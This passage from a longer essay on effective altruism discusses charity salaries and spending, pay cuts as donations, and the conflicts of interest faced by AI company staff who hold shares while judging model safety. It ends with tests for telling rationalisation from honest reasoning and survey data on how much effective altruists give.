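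The resale estimate looks foolish in hindsight, and Cotton-Barratt later said he had also underestimated staffing and maintenance costs and had hoped for more excellent events than took place. All of these errors favoured buying the house. Wishful thinking would produce such errors, but so would the optimiser's curse, since people seldom buy a house whose benefits they have underestimated. Cotton-Barratt and his wife put some of their own money into the purchase, which suggests that he believed in it. A better test of bias would be whether the same people would have paid as much for an equally practical but unattractive building.

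### Whether charities should pay well

The same question applies to salaries, where the case for high pay is that low pay excludes good people. The fundraiser Dan Pallotta compared the $400,000 that a typical Stanford business graduate earned at 38 with the $84,000 average for the head of an American hunger charity. Few people will give up the $316,000 difference every year, and those with children or mortgages may be unable to afford even a much smaller cut. One recruiter at an effective altruist organisation said candidates asked why such important work didn't pay above the market rate more often than they asked why it paid so much.

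The case against high pay is that it attracts people who care less about the mission. One critic, who had worked for the climate group Extinction Rebellion and a related animal group for about £800 a month, worried about salaries above $150,000 because less altruistic researchers might choose questions that interested them, and less altruistic managers might hire people like themselves. The critic suggested paying up to 80 per cent of the market rate, falling to 60 per cent for someone who could earn $200,000 elsewhere.

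Willingness to accept low pay is an imperfect test of commitment to effective altruism, though. Research led by Caviola found a correlation of only about 0.24 between people's willingness to help others, including distant strangers, and their interest in helping effectively. Someone could willingly work for very little at a charity that achieves nothing. But another researcher thought the questionnaires weren't good enough to settle this, and low pay might still screen out people who had only learned to say the right things in interviews.

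High pay at one charity can also harm other charities. In *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers* (2025), the economist Seema Jayachandran worried that GiveWell's salaries were "golden handcuffs" that kept people there when they could do more good elsewhere. She knew of two recent cases in which charities had tried to recruit people who were very keen on the job but earned considerably more at GiveWell or the Gates Foundation.

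Suppose a charity raises the salary it offers from $90,000 to $140,000 to hire its first-choice candidate. If five colleagues then need a $20,000 rise each to keep pay fair, the total extra cost is $150,000 a year. The charity would be sensible to hire its second choice unless the first was worth at least $150,000 a year more to it.

A GiveWell employee replied that it sets pay by looking at organisations that do similar work and hire similar people, and that the effect on other charities is not a factor in its written policy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has started offering a modest payment to staff who leave voluntarily, to make leaving easier. Many of GiveWell's best-paid staff could probably earn more in business, so their salaries aren't necessarily extravagant. Jayachandran suggested collecting data on where employees came from, what other jobs they considered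 and where they went next. High pay would be widening the pool of talent if most of them would otherwise have worked in finance, but would mainly be moving people between charities if most came from other charities.

### Whether a pay cut counts as a donation

People who accept low pay often don't donate much. One AI safety researcher gave three possible reasons: people in the field want a comfortable life and savings, they have expensive needs, and their work does far more good than their donations could. The needs can be real. The researcher put rent for a one-bedroom flat in San Francisco at $2,962 a month, which is over half of a $65,000 salary before tax.

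The third reason is weaker than it sounds. The researcher reckoned that giving away 20 per cent of that salary would add only 20 per cent to a person's impact, even if the money helped to fund someone equally good. But to add as much by working harder, someone with a 40-hour week would need to work 48 hours. Donating would be a mistake if it made the person so miserable that they got a fifth less done, but giving 2 or 3 per cent would affect few people that badly.

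Others say they have already given by taking the job. Two founders who each pay themselves $40,000 instead of $90,000 save their charity $100,000 a year, and it seems unfair to call them less generous than a banker who donates $20,000.

A thought experiment about twins shows how this can go wrong. Anna and Belinda each earn $100,000 for the same work at an AI safety organisation. Anna has always worked there and donates 3 per cent of her salary. Belinda gave up a job paying $1 million, donates nothing and considers herself to have given $900,000. She has sacrificed far more, but charities get $3,000 more from Anna. The thought experiment's author thought Anna's attitude was better for the movement. A critic thought Belinda's was healthier because it limits what the movement can ask of people who already tend to overwork.

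Most people can't be as sure as Belinda of what they gave up. Suppose Martin earns $100,000 and says he could earn $200,000 at a technology company:

- If he has only an even chance of getting that job, and would otherwise earn $120,000, his expected alternative is $160,000. The pay cut is $60,000.
- If he would pay 35 per cent tax on the difference, he loses $39,000 of spending money.
- If he would happily give up $15,000 a year to avoid the company's dull meetings, his sacrifice is worth about $24,000 to him.

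He has still given up a lot, but less than a quarter of the $100,000 he claims. Someone who turns down a job at an AI company that pays partly in shares could instead underestimate their sacrifice, since the shares might become very valuable.

The charity also doesn't necessarily gain as much as he gives up. If it could hire someone equally good for $100,000, his pay cut saves it nothing. If it would have to pay $130,000, he is in effect giving it $30,000 a year.

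### Too much self-denial

Some effective altruists make the mistake of spending too little. They spend an afternoon saving $20, or refuse to pay for a bigger stall at a student fair that would attract more members. Guilt about small pleasures can also wear people out. One AI safety researcher tried giving up restaurant meals and travel, but became too demotivated to work properly.

Burnout can easily cost more than frugality saves. Suppose Martin's work is worth $180,000 a year, and he saves $5,000 a year by never taking a holiday. After five years he has saved $25,000, but he is exhausted and quits five years earlier than he otherwise would have. Even if his replacement is 90 per cent as good, the charity loses $90,000 worth of work over those five years.

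But the threat of burnout is also a convenient excuse, because nobody can observe the breakdown that a holiday prevented. The examples in these debates are mostly anecdotes, which don't show how much comfort people need. Martin might need two weeks by the sea every year but not a five-star hotel.

### Admitting to selfishness

Martin could avoid much of this arithmetic by saying that he takes taxis because he likes them. The AI safety researcher did something similar by listing a high standard of living among "important selfish wants". Admitting that some spending is for oneself, like keeping Schubert and Caviola's separate budget for personal spending, makes it easier to notice when a purchase, such as a restaurant meal, does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

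Singer could reply that admitting to a selfish choice doesn't make it right, and on his strong principle it wouldn't. But if Martin says he simply prefers taxis, he gives his colleagues no reason to think that taking them is a moral duty.

Admitting a selfish motive puts a person at a social disadvantage, since people tend to trust someone who always has a noble reason ready. If a movement treats every such admission as a disgrace, its members will make fewer of them and offer more elaborate arguments about productivity. People may also admit to a small selfish motive, such as liking good food, while overlooking a larger one, such as wanting their friends' admiration.

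Admitting to selfishness is enough only when people are spending their own money. Martin can take the taxi for any reason he likes if he pays for it out of what he keeps for himself, but if he charges it to the charity, he needs to show that the donors paying for it get at least $50 worth of work in return.

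## Holding shares in an AI company while judging its conduct

Martin's liking for taxis may bias his estimate of how much work he'll do at home, but it won't change what he thinks about pandemics. Owning shares in an AI company, however, could change what someone thinks about AI. Someone whose savings depend on the company has a reason to hope that its work is safe and that the world is better off with it. If they plan to donate the money, they also have a moral reason to hope so.

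Most of this debate concerns Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic warns that AI could cause a catastrophe but builds it anyway. The usual defence is that somebody will build it, so careful people had better be in the lead. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, quotes a version in which the "good guys" need to control the technology. Leah reasoned similarly when she thought that another trader would do the same harm in her place. The argument may well be right, but an Anthropic shareholder has a financial reason to want it to be right.

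### Carlsmith and Scholl

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had worked on AI risk since 2019, to help Anthropic design Claude's character. In a long post explaining the move, he wrote that companies like Anthropic were building something with at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that none of them had an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. He also thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own. He promised to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares fall, but accepted that some risk of distorted incentives would remain.

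Adam Scholl asked why Carlsmith was taking shares at all. Carlsmith's new job might involve judging whether it was safe to train Claude further or release it, and Scholl thought a basic precaution was to make sure Carlsmith wouldn't lose a huge sum of money if the answer was no. Scholl thought people who assess risk at AI companies should ideally sell their shares in other AI companies too, but that this mattered less because employees have far more influence over their own company's value.

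Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, and said it could do harm in two ways. An evaluator might misjudge the evidence without noticing, or might see clearly that stopping was best for the world and still not want to lose the money. The second would be selfishness rather than rationalisation. Refusing the shares would help with both.

He decided to accept them anyway, at least for now, because the sum was too large to turn down casually. One reason was that he could donate some of it. He guessed that many effective altruists should be glad that some Anthropic staff, including some who work on safety, had taken shares, depending on how much they gave and to whom. But he also wrote that he cared about "both altruistic and non-altruistic values", and mentioned his own freedom and security, helping his family and perhaps having children.

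Carlsmith's reasoning is easier to examine because he is candid and doesn't claim that every dollar is for humanity. A reader can ask whether the donations alone would justify the conflict of interest. But unlike Martin's decision to take a taxi at his own expense, Carlsmith's choice isn't private, because other people would bear most of the harm if the shares did bias an evaluation of Claude.

Carlsmith planned to reconsider once he knew more about the job, and to give up the shares if that seemed right. This is sensible, since he couldn't yet know how much influence he would have. But giving them up will probably get harder. New employees don't own their shares until they have stayed long enough for them to vest. After a few years, Carlsmith would be giving up money he was used to having.

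### Whether people notice the effect of money

A colleague at Anthropic told Scholl that holding shares hardly affected their decisions. They weren't sure they had ever thought about their own shares when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. They had found it easy to pledge half of the shares to charity. They said that if the value of the shares drove their behaviour, they would put more effort into reducing their tax bill.

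Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that it has no effect. The colleague accepted that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it, but said that many other things also biased them, such as their friends, their secure and prestigious job and the pleasure of being an insider. They thought the shares added very little.

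The reply is right about introspection, as the medical device consultant discovered. The colleague's other evidence is better because it concerns behaviour. Someone who neglects their taxes and gives away half their shares probably isn't obsessed with money, but could still be biased by it. A record of arguing for costly safety measures would be even better evidence if it included the measures the colleague considered but never proposed.

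Fortune (2026) interviewed a researcher called Ho who had just left OpenAI and was "stressing about what's going to happen" to his shares there, which were a huge part of his wealth. He suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on theirs. This suggests that people with similar stakes can differ a lot in how much they think about them, though it isn't evidence that the shares had affected anyone's views on safety.

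The colleague may also be right that friends and workmates distort people's judgement more than shares do. Others in the discussion drew the opposite lesson, that safety staff should refuse shares and also plan how to resist the opinions of the people around them. Pessimists face social pressure too, since someone whose friends all expect a catastrophe would find it awkward to change their mind.

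Another commenter thought that a person whose judgement could be swayed by shares was wrong for the job in the first place. This would be a good point if the choice were between money and human survival, but people can measure so little about AI risk that they will rarely know whether a particular decision matters that much. An honourable person who would never knowingly endanger the world for $1 million might still interpret an ambiguous test result generously. The experiments on moral wiggle room found selfish behaviour in situations of this kind.

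### The pledges at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the company had sold 980 million of them at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The price closed at $97.17 on the first day and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. At the offer price, these were the sums intended for good causes:

| Source | Value at $83 a share |
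|---|---|
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion |
| Shares pledged by employees (estimate) | $20 billion |
| Company's match for employees' pledges (estimate) | $46 billion |

The founders' promise is the largest and the least certain. The company's filing calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled when they will give or to whom. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that the seven together hold about 1.69 billion shares. If they keep the promise in full, they will still have about $4 billion each.

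It is too early to blame the founders for not having given more. Lock-ups stop them from selling shares for up to 365 days after the company lists, and most other holders for up to 180. All seven founders planned to sell some shares in the offering, but the October filing left the number of shares blank. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had already moved 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the offer price, into donor-advised funds, and he still votes them.

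Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company has 5,300 employees, about half of whom take part in the donation programme. For every share pledged, the company adds three for longer-serving employees or one for newer employees. One employee said that the match covered up to half of an early employee's shares and up to a quarter of a later one's, and another described their pledge as legally binding. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

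Founders can give away nearly all their shares without losing their power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters but no right to profits. A company belonging to the seven founders holds this share. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that founders can help decide how its votes are cast as long as they keep 2 per cent of the ordinary shares they held at the listing.

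This removes one respectable reason for keeping the shares, which is that giving them away might hand control to people who care less about safety. It also means the founders give up less by pledging than it seems, because they keep their influence.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. The filing describes its trustees as "financially disinterested", so Anthropic already accepts Scholl's principle for the people at the top. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

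### What a pledge changes

Suppose an employee called Omar has $5 million in Anthropic shares and has to advise on whether to delay a new model. The delay would make AI safer but would cut the share price by 20 per cent. His losses depend on what he has pledged:

| Omar's pledge | Loss to Omar | Loss to charities |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | None |
| 80%, legally binding | $200,000 | $800,000 |
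| 50%, legally binding, with a 3-to-1 match | $500,000 | $2 million |

An 80 per cent pledge removes most of Omar's selfish reason to oppose the delay and replaces it with a charitable one. The match makes the charitable reason much stronger. In the bottom row, it adds $7.5 million in shares to his $2.5 million, so $10 million for charities depends on the share price.

If he could revoke the 80 per cent pledge, his private stake would be between $200,000 and $1 million. With a one-in-four chance that he would change his mind and keep everything, his expected stake would be $400,000.

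An impartial person would give some weight to the share price, since charities lose money if it falls, but it would be a mistake to give it too much. At $5,000 per life saved, the $800,000 in the middle row would save 160 people. If AI threatens all eight billion people alive, a delay that reduced the chance of extinction by one in 50 million would also save 160 people on average. Omar's own donations should therefore hardly matter to his advice.

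The colleague who defended holding shares also said they cared about much the same charities as many of their co-workers, so they already wanted Anthropic's shares to do well for the sake of everybody else's donations. They thought giving up their own shares would reduce this charitable incentive by only about 1 per cent. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks one employee can remove the whole conflict by refusing shares, but it also implies that the charitable incentive is very large and that people who own no shares may feel it too.

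The four sums in the first table come to $248 billion, so a 20 per cent fall would cost good causes about $50 billion. At $5,000 per life, that money would save ten million people, and the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by at least one in 800 to make up for the loss. That test is too strict, because nobody could spend $50 billion at $5,000 per life, some of the money will go to other things, and anyone who cares about future generations would accept a much smaller reduction in risk. Still, nobody can measure whether a delay reduces the risk by one in 500 or one in 10,000. An employee who wanted to protect all those donations could choose one in 10,000, and no colleague could disprove it.

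Charities funded by shares in an AI company depend on the company's success until somebody sells the shares. Pollard reports that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. If the nonprofit keeps the shares, its budget still depends on Anthropic. According to one Anthropic employee, many who were able to sell shares early used the money to buy more through their stock options, because they expected to have more to donate later. That could be an excellent way to fund charities, but it makes employees and charities more dependent on the company.

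### Karnofsky's disclosures

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and helped build Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. When he left Open Philanthropy for a think tank, he gave the marriage as one reason his role in Open Philanthropy's grants needed to be clear. In the discussion of his *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, a reader guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if the world paused AI development, and asked whether he was doing anything about it.

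Karnofsky said that his wife had no immediate plan to sell or donate all her shares. He said that it was her decision, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial about her company whether she owned shares or not. He wrote that he had a "significant conflict of interest that isn't going away", and that people would have to decide for themselves how much it mattered.

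The point about voting rights was reasonable then but is much weaker now that the founders' control no longer depends on keeping most of their shares. The point about impartiality is only partly right. Giving up the shares wouldn't stop him from wanting his wife to succeed, but it would remove a large financial stake from the decision. Her 241 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Even if she gives away 80 per cent of them, a 20 per cent fall in the price would cost the couple $800 million.

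Karnofsky also said that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would reduce the value of the shares if it affected them at all. The claim about share value is useful evidence because other people can check it policy by policy. A critic had worried that the voluntary safety standards Karnofsky was working on would mainly help AI companies avoid regulation. But Karnofsky had also said that such standards weren't enough, and that governments should almost certainly impose stricter ones.

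Mathews and Goldman (2025) report that Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on safety strategy. By September 2026 he had about 264,500 stock options and share units of his own, worth at most $22 million at the offer price, or about a thousandth of his wife's stake.

Speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, he has described when he thinks an AI company should stop. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would want no part in building it. In less clear cases, he would ask what stopping would achieve. Governments and rival companies might take the warning seriously, or they might laugh and carry on. He called this an inherently difficult political judgement, which seems true. The value of the shares could easily influence that judgement, because both answers are plausible.

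Disclosing the conflict informs readers but doesn't remove it. The conflict also doesn't show that Karnofsky is wrong. He has pointed out that much of the advice on safety standards will come from people who work for AI companies, and that they can't all be excluded. They often know the most about how the technology works.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later. He was ready to lose his shares rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. TIME puts their value at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo said they were probably at least 85 per cent of his family's wealth. He wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI later, though he didn't yet know what he would say and wasn't sure that the sacrifice was worth it.

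Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that OpenAI's chief executive said the company had never cancelled anyone's vested shares under these agreements and that he hadn't known about the clause. Kokotajlo's choice is still just as impressive, because he expected to lose the money when he made it.

He could have found a moral argument for signing, and it might even have been a good one. Two million dollars would pay for a lot of AI safety research, and he had no particular criticism in mind that it would matter to withhold. His refusal shows that people don't always accept the conclusion that suits them.

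Those who signed weren't necessarily biased either. Some may have had nothing critical to say, or needed the money. But an agreement like this affects what outsiders hear, because the people who keep their shares have promised not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo later joined other current and former AI company staff in a public letter. They argued that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and asked for protection for employees who give warnings.

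### Who identifies with effective altruism

Anthropic's founders aren't simply a group of effective altruists who became rich. Dario Amodei said in 2023 that he didn't consider himself one, though he was very sympathetic to a lot of effective altruism. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, which she thought was a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that the movement wasn't a theme of the organisation.

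Shultz thinks the Amodeis are "full of it" and lists their connections to effective altruism. Dario Amodei was involved with GiveWell as early as 2008, and in 2010 he wrote a post for it about which charity should get his $10,000. The website for Daniela Amodei's 2017 wedding to Karnofsky said they were both excited about effective altruism. Other founders reportedly took a strong interest in effective altruism when they shared a house in San Francisco.

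These connections are real, and after Bankman-Fried's conviction the founders had an obvious reason to play them down. But they may also have changed their minds, or they may agree with much of the movement without wanting to belong to it. Shultz shows that effective altruism influenced some of the founders, which Dario Amodei doesn't deny, but doesn't show that they are lying about what they call themselves now.

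The effective altruist label makes no difference to the conflict of interest, because any shareholder loses money when the share price falls. But it does affect what the founders' behaviour can show about the movement. Critics shouldn't count all seven as effective altruists who rationalised getting rich if they break their pledges, and the movement shouldn't claim all the credit if they keep them.

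### Paying safety staff in cash

Carlsmith listed several ways for AI companies to reduce the conflict, without settling on one. The most thorough would be for no employee of any leading AI company to hold shares. Young companies often pay in shares because they are short of cash, but Anthropic is not. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion. If it employed 500 safety staff and gave each of them $500,000 a year in cash instead of shares, the cost would be $250 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of its cash.

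A narrower option is to pay only the safety staff in cash, while keeping their total pay equal to everyone else's. But it would stay equal only if the share price didn't change. Investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share in spring 2026 and $83 in November. If an evaluator had taken $300,000 in cash that spring, a colleague's $300,000 in shares would have grown to about $423,000 by November. The deal would have been fair, because the price could also have fallen, but it might not have felt fair to the evaluator. The evaluator would also have missed the company's match on donated shares, unless Anthropic agreed to match gifts of cash.

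Carlsmith also considered paying safety staff substantially less than other researchers. He worried that many strong researchers care somewhat about safety but also about money, and would choose to work on making AI more powerful instead. This seems a serious drawback, because a less biased evaluator isn't much use if they are too inexperienced to spot a dangerous model.

The last possibility was informal pressure on safety staff to refuse their shares. It wouldn't require the company's agreement, but it would work best on the most conscientious people, who may need it least. The others would keep their shares and perhaps get richer than the colleagues who refused.

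Employees who hold shares can do some good by arguing against their own interests. One person in the discussion imagined an employee telling colleagues that a safety measure would hurt everybody's shares, including their own, and that they should adopt it anyway. Colleagues might well find that employee more persuasive than someone with nothing to lose. Outsiders are harder to convince, since many already believe that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful.

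Paying safety evaluators the same amount in cash instead of shares looks like the best of these options. It would cost Anthropic little and wouldn't depend on anyone being unusually selfless. It wouldn't make the evaluators independent, because they would still want to keep their salaries and their friends. As Carlsmith pointed out, the company's leaders also have the most shares and the most influence. An evaluator with no shares could report that a model was too dangerous to release, but executives with billions of dollars at stake would still help decide what to do.

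## How to tell a rationalisation from an honest reason

An evaluator who owns millions of dollars in shares can still be right that a model is safe. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, and people who accuse others of rationalising easily commit it.

The accusation of rationalising is also too easy to make, because almost everybody gains something from what they believe. A critic can say that Nina invests her bonus because she wants the money, and Nina can reply that the critic runs a charity that needs donations this year. Both may be right about the other's motives, but those motives don't show when it is best to give.

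Critics aren't neutral either. Most people who find effective altruism unconvincing read an article or two and move on. One critic of the movement has pointed out that the few who spend weeks attacking it usually have some further motive, such as anger, politics or the fun of proving people wrong.

Critics may also misjudge what richer people can spare. Berman, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020), in *Passing the Buck to the Wealthier*, asked 505 people online to imagine a household income of $50,000 and say how much they ought to give to charity. The less people earned, the more they thought they should give at $50,000. A study of 1,002 people found the same pattern when they judged somebody else on that income. People with higher incomes reported having little to spare, and thought those richer than themselves should give more. A critic on $40,000 may therefore overestimate how easily Leah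 could give half of $300,000, while Leah may put off giving because she thinks billionaires should give first. Her own sense of what she can spare is a poor guide too, since Berman and colleagues cite a survey in which only 36 per cent of people with $5 million in assets felt financially secure.

### What convenience changes

Convenience does matter to anyone who relies on Nina's judgement. Suppose a friend has no time to study the case for giving later and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of being sound. Then he hears that Nina accepts it. What he should conclude depends on how often she would accept a bad argument:

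| Type of argument | Chance she accepts it if it is sound | Chance she accepts it if it is unsound | Chance it is sound, given that she accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Inconvenient | 90% | 20% | 82% |

Suppose Nina hears 100 sound arguments and 100 unsound ones. If they are all convenient, she accepts 90 of the sound ones and 60 of the unsound ones, so 90 of the 150 she accepts (60%) are sound. If they are all inconvenient, she accepts 90 of the sound ones and 20 of the unsound ones, so 90 of the 110 she accepts (about 82%) are sound.

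On these figures, Nina's acceptance of a convenient argument is weak evidence that the argument is sound. If she accepted 90 per cent of both the sound and the unsound ones, her friend would learn nothing from her acceptance and should still put the chance that the argument is sound at 50 per cent.

The percentages are invented, and someone who dislikes a conclusion probably rejects some sound arguments for it as well. But even if Nina accepted only 60 per cent of sound inconvenient arguments, her accepting one would raise the probability that it was sound to 75 per cent, which is still higher than for a convenient argument she accepted.

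Agreement among several people is weaker evidence than it appears. If five people like Nina accepted the convenient argument independently, the friend's confidence in it could rise from 50 to 88 per cent. But if the five are colleagues who own the same shares, read the same blog posts and eat lunch together, their agreement provides closer to one person's worth of evidence than five.

The friend needs this calculation only because he hasn't examined the argument. He should check the argument himself if he can. But some of it depends on guesses, such as how generous Nina will be in 2036, and for those he has little evidence except her word.

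### Suspicious convergence

Gregory Lewis, a doctor and effective altruist, gave an example of a common pattern in convenient arguments. Oliver says that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares more about human welfare, Oliver says the opera is best for that too.

Lewis called this suspicious convergence. The best option by one standard is seldom the best by another, even when the two standards broadly agree. Fast runners tend to be good at throwing, but we'd be surprised if the world's best sprinter also threw the discus furthest. Training for one event takes time away from the other, and one of the many people who run fairly well can probably throw further than the best sprinter.

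Suppose Nina could use her bonus in 20 ways, and how well each one suited her was unrelated to how much it helped the world. The option that suited her best would have only a 1 in 20 chance of also being the one that helped the most.

Lewis also suggested watching what people do after they change their minds. Someone newly convinced that the distant future matters most would normally give to different charities or think about a different career. If they carry on exactly as before and find new reasons for doing so, they should be suspicious of themselves. Lewis admitted having made such arguments for global poverty charities, and doubted that the merits of a medical career had much to do with staying in one.

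Convergence between self-interest and altruism is less surprising when there are few options. If Nina has only two job offers, the one she prefers will also be the better one for the world half the time by chance. If how much she likes a job and how much good it does follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, this will happen two-thirds of the time.

Agreement between self-interest and altruism is also less surprising when both reward the same thing. A selfish investor and a patient donor both want high returns, so we should expect them to buy some of the same shares. Likewise, a high salary helps both Leah and the charities she supports. It would be much more surprising if giving away the share of her salary that was best for the world left her with exactly enough for the flat she wanted.

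People can also see convergence where there isn't any. In one discussion, someone suggested deworming pills as a possible example because they seemed to help children's education as well as their health. A reader objected that the pills were recommended mainly for their effect on people's later earnings, presumably through education.

Modest claims deserve less suspicion. Lewis doubted that a vegan diet could be best for animals, the environment, health and taste all at once, but found it much more believable that the diet was best overall despite tasting worse. Nina would also be more believable if she said that investing was probably slightly better for charities and certainly much nicer for her.

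### Cohen and the rich egalitarians

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen was similarly puzzled by people who believe in equality and stay rich. He grew up among communists in Montreal, a few of whom were very wealthy. One of them, sitting in his plush office in a building he owned, told Cohen how wonderful it was to see Soviet factories running without a capitalist in sight.

In his lecture *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, Cohen accepts that rich egalitarians who keep their money are sincere, and admits that he gives away only a fraction of his own high income. He begins with Bulstrode, the banker in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, who "explained the gratification of his desires into satisfactory agreement" with his beliefs. Cohen separates excuses from justifications. A rich egalitarian who says "I should give more, but I'm no saint" is making an excuse and admits to falling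 short. The people who puzzle Cohen think keeping the money is consistent with their principles, so they need a justification.

Some rich egalitarians say their money would be a drop in the ocean. Cohen replies that it could transform many people's lives, and that people who make this argument usually give something already, which is an even smaller drop. Others say that charity leaves the unequal power behind poverty untouched. Cohen thinks it would be grotesque to tell poor people that you won't help them because your real objection is to the system.

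The philosopher Thomas Nagel had defended people who would happily pay higher taxes but don't give the same amount voluntarily. He thought that having to decide to give puts an excessive burden on the will. Cohen points out that they could sign a standing order once and stop thinking about it. He then describes a clever test, which he partly credits to Martin Wilkinson. A voter finds a ballot paper and a standing-order form side by side:

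- The vote for the Equality Party takes effect only if it decides the election. The party would then tax the voter by a fixed amount.
- The standing order takes effect only if the party loses. It would take exactly the same amount.

Signing either form takes the same effort and could cost the same amount, so a person who will sign only the ballot paper can't use the difficulty of deciding as an excuse for not signing the other. Cohen's test removes the stated reason to see whether people still keep the money, whereas Exley's experiments removed the selfish motive to see whether people still marked down gambles for charity.

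The test doesn't rule out every justification. Cohen gives some weight to the worry about falling behind one's peers, as when a father has to explain to his daughter why she can't have a new bicycle when the boy next door has one. He also thinks people used to wealth may suffer more from living modestly than people who were never wealthy.

The argument closest to effective altruism is that rich egalitarians should keep their money because it helps them promote equality. It lets them meet the police commissioner at parties, entertain politicians and work for the cause without needing a salary. Cohen thinks it would be dogmatic to say this could never be true, and finds it more credible in America than in Britain. He doesn't reach a verdict on rich egalitarians as a whole.

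If this argument is right, giving the money away would be a mistake, whereas the bicycle argument shows only that keeping some of it is allowed. The stronger claim is also easier to test. For example, someone who says they need a large house to entertain politicians should be able to name the politicians who came.

A person can also keep money without claiming that every dollar of it is for somebody else. Macleod (2012), in *If You're a Libertarian, How Come You're So Rich?*, argues that a rich socialist who gives away part of their excess wealth and works for democratic reform doesn't act wrongly by keeping the rest. But Macleod thinks they still fall short of their ideals and should hope to do better. This position seems more honest than that claim for many effective altruists, though people can get comfortable with falling short.

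### Signs that could tell them apart

Nobody can observe a motive directly. But if Nina really cares about the reason she gives, she should act on it even when it stops suiting her. Here are four things an observer could look at:

| What to look at | If the stated reason is sincere | If the person is rationalising | Innocent explanation for a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share given as income rises | Someone who said they couldn't afford more gives a larger share | The share stays flat or falls | A promise to give a fixed percentage, or new dependents |
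| Response when the argument changes | The plan changes too | A new argument supports the old plan | They had several good reasons all along |
| Response to binding terms | They accept, or give a specific reason for refusing | They want to keep their options open | They need savings or expect to find a better charity |
| Scrutiny of unwelcome evidence | They check it as carefully as welcome evidence | They look for flaws mainly in evidence they dislike | The unwelcome study really was worse |

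The signs of rationalisation depend on what the person said earlier. Suppose Leah earns $60,000, gives 5 per cent and says she can't afford more. If she still gives 5 per cent when she earns $300,000, she keeps $285,000, and her old explanation no longer works. But if she had instead promised to give a tenth and still gives a tenth, she has kept her promise.

Nina says she is investing because her returns will outpace the rising cost of doing good. If they stop doing so, then by her own reasoning she should give now. If she decides instead that she needs ten more years to learn about charities, her friends could reasonably wonder whether she is rationalising. One new reason proves little, since learning is a good reason to wait, but a third or fourth reason for the same plan would be hard to explain as anything other than rationalisation.

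Knowing whether the personal interest or the moral reasoning came first can also help. Lewis noted that Oliver might have chosen the opera after an honest search for what was best. To find out whether opera lovers are biased, researchers could compare people who loved opera before they thought about human welfare with people who came to opera afterwards. If the first group were much more likely to think opera was best for welfare, that would suggest bias in one group or the other. The same comparison would work for employees who heard the case for holding AI shares before they owned any and those who heard it afterwards.

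Accepting binding terms is stronger evidence of an honest reason than refusing them is of a rationalisation. Nina loses her claim to the money if she puts it in a donor-advised fund, so she is unlikely to do it just for show. If she refuses, she may be rationalising, or she may be worried about losing her job.

### What effective altruists give at different incomes

Of these four signs, only the share people give has much data behind it, and the data are old. The latest large survey to report giving by income is Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which covers donations made in 2019. Of the 2,056 people who took part, 1,423 said how much they had given:

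| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median donation | $528 |
| Mean donation | $7,516 |
| Median share of income given | 2.96% |
| Share of respondents' combined income given | 9.44% |
| People who gave at least a tenth of their income | 20% |

The 9.44 per cent and 20 per cent figures use estimates for people whose incomes were missing or very low. The same adjustment lowers the median share to 2.0 per cent.

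A few large donors account for the gap between 2.96 and 9.44 per cent. In the survey, 1.3 per cent of donors gave 60 per cent of the money. If nine people each earn $50,000 and give 3 per cent, and a tenth earns $500,000 and gives 20 per cent, the group gives about 12 per cent of its combined income, although the typical person gives 3. People can quote whichever figure suits their view of effective altruists, but the median is a better guide to what a typical member does.

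Richer effective altruists gave more money but roughly the same share of their income. After allowing for age, time in the movement and several other characteristics, Rethink Priorities estimated that donations rose by 0.948 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra income, so someone who earned twice as much gave about 93 per cent more. In a separate model, the share given rose by about 4 per cent with each doubling of income, for example from 5 to 5.2 per cent, but the margin of error included a small fall.

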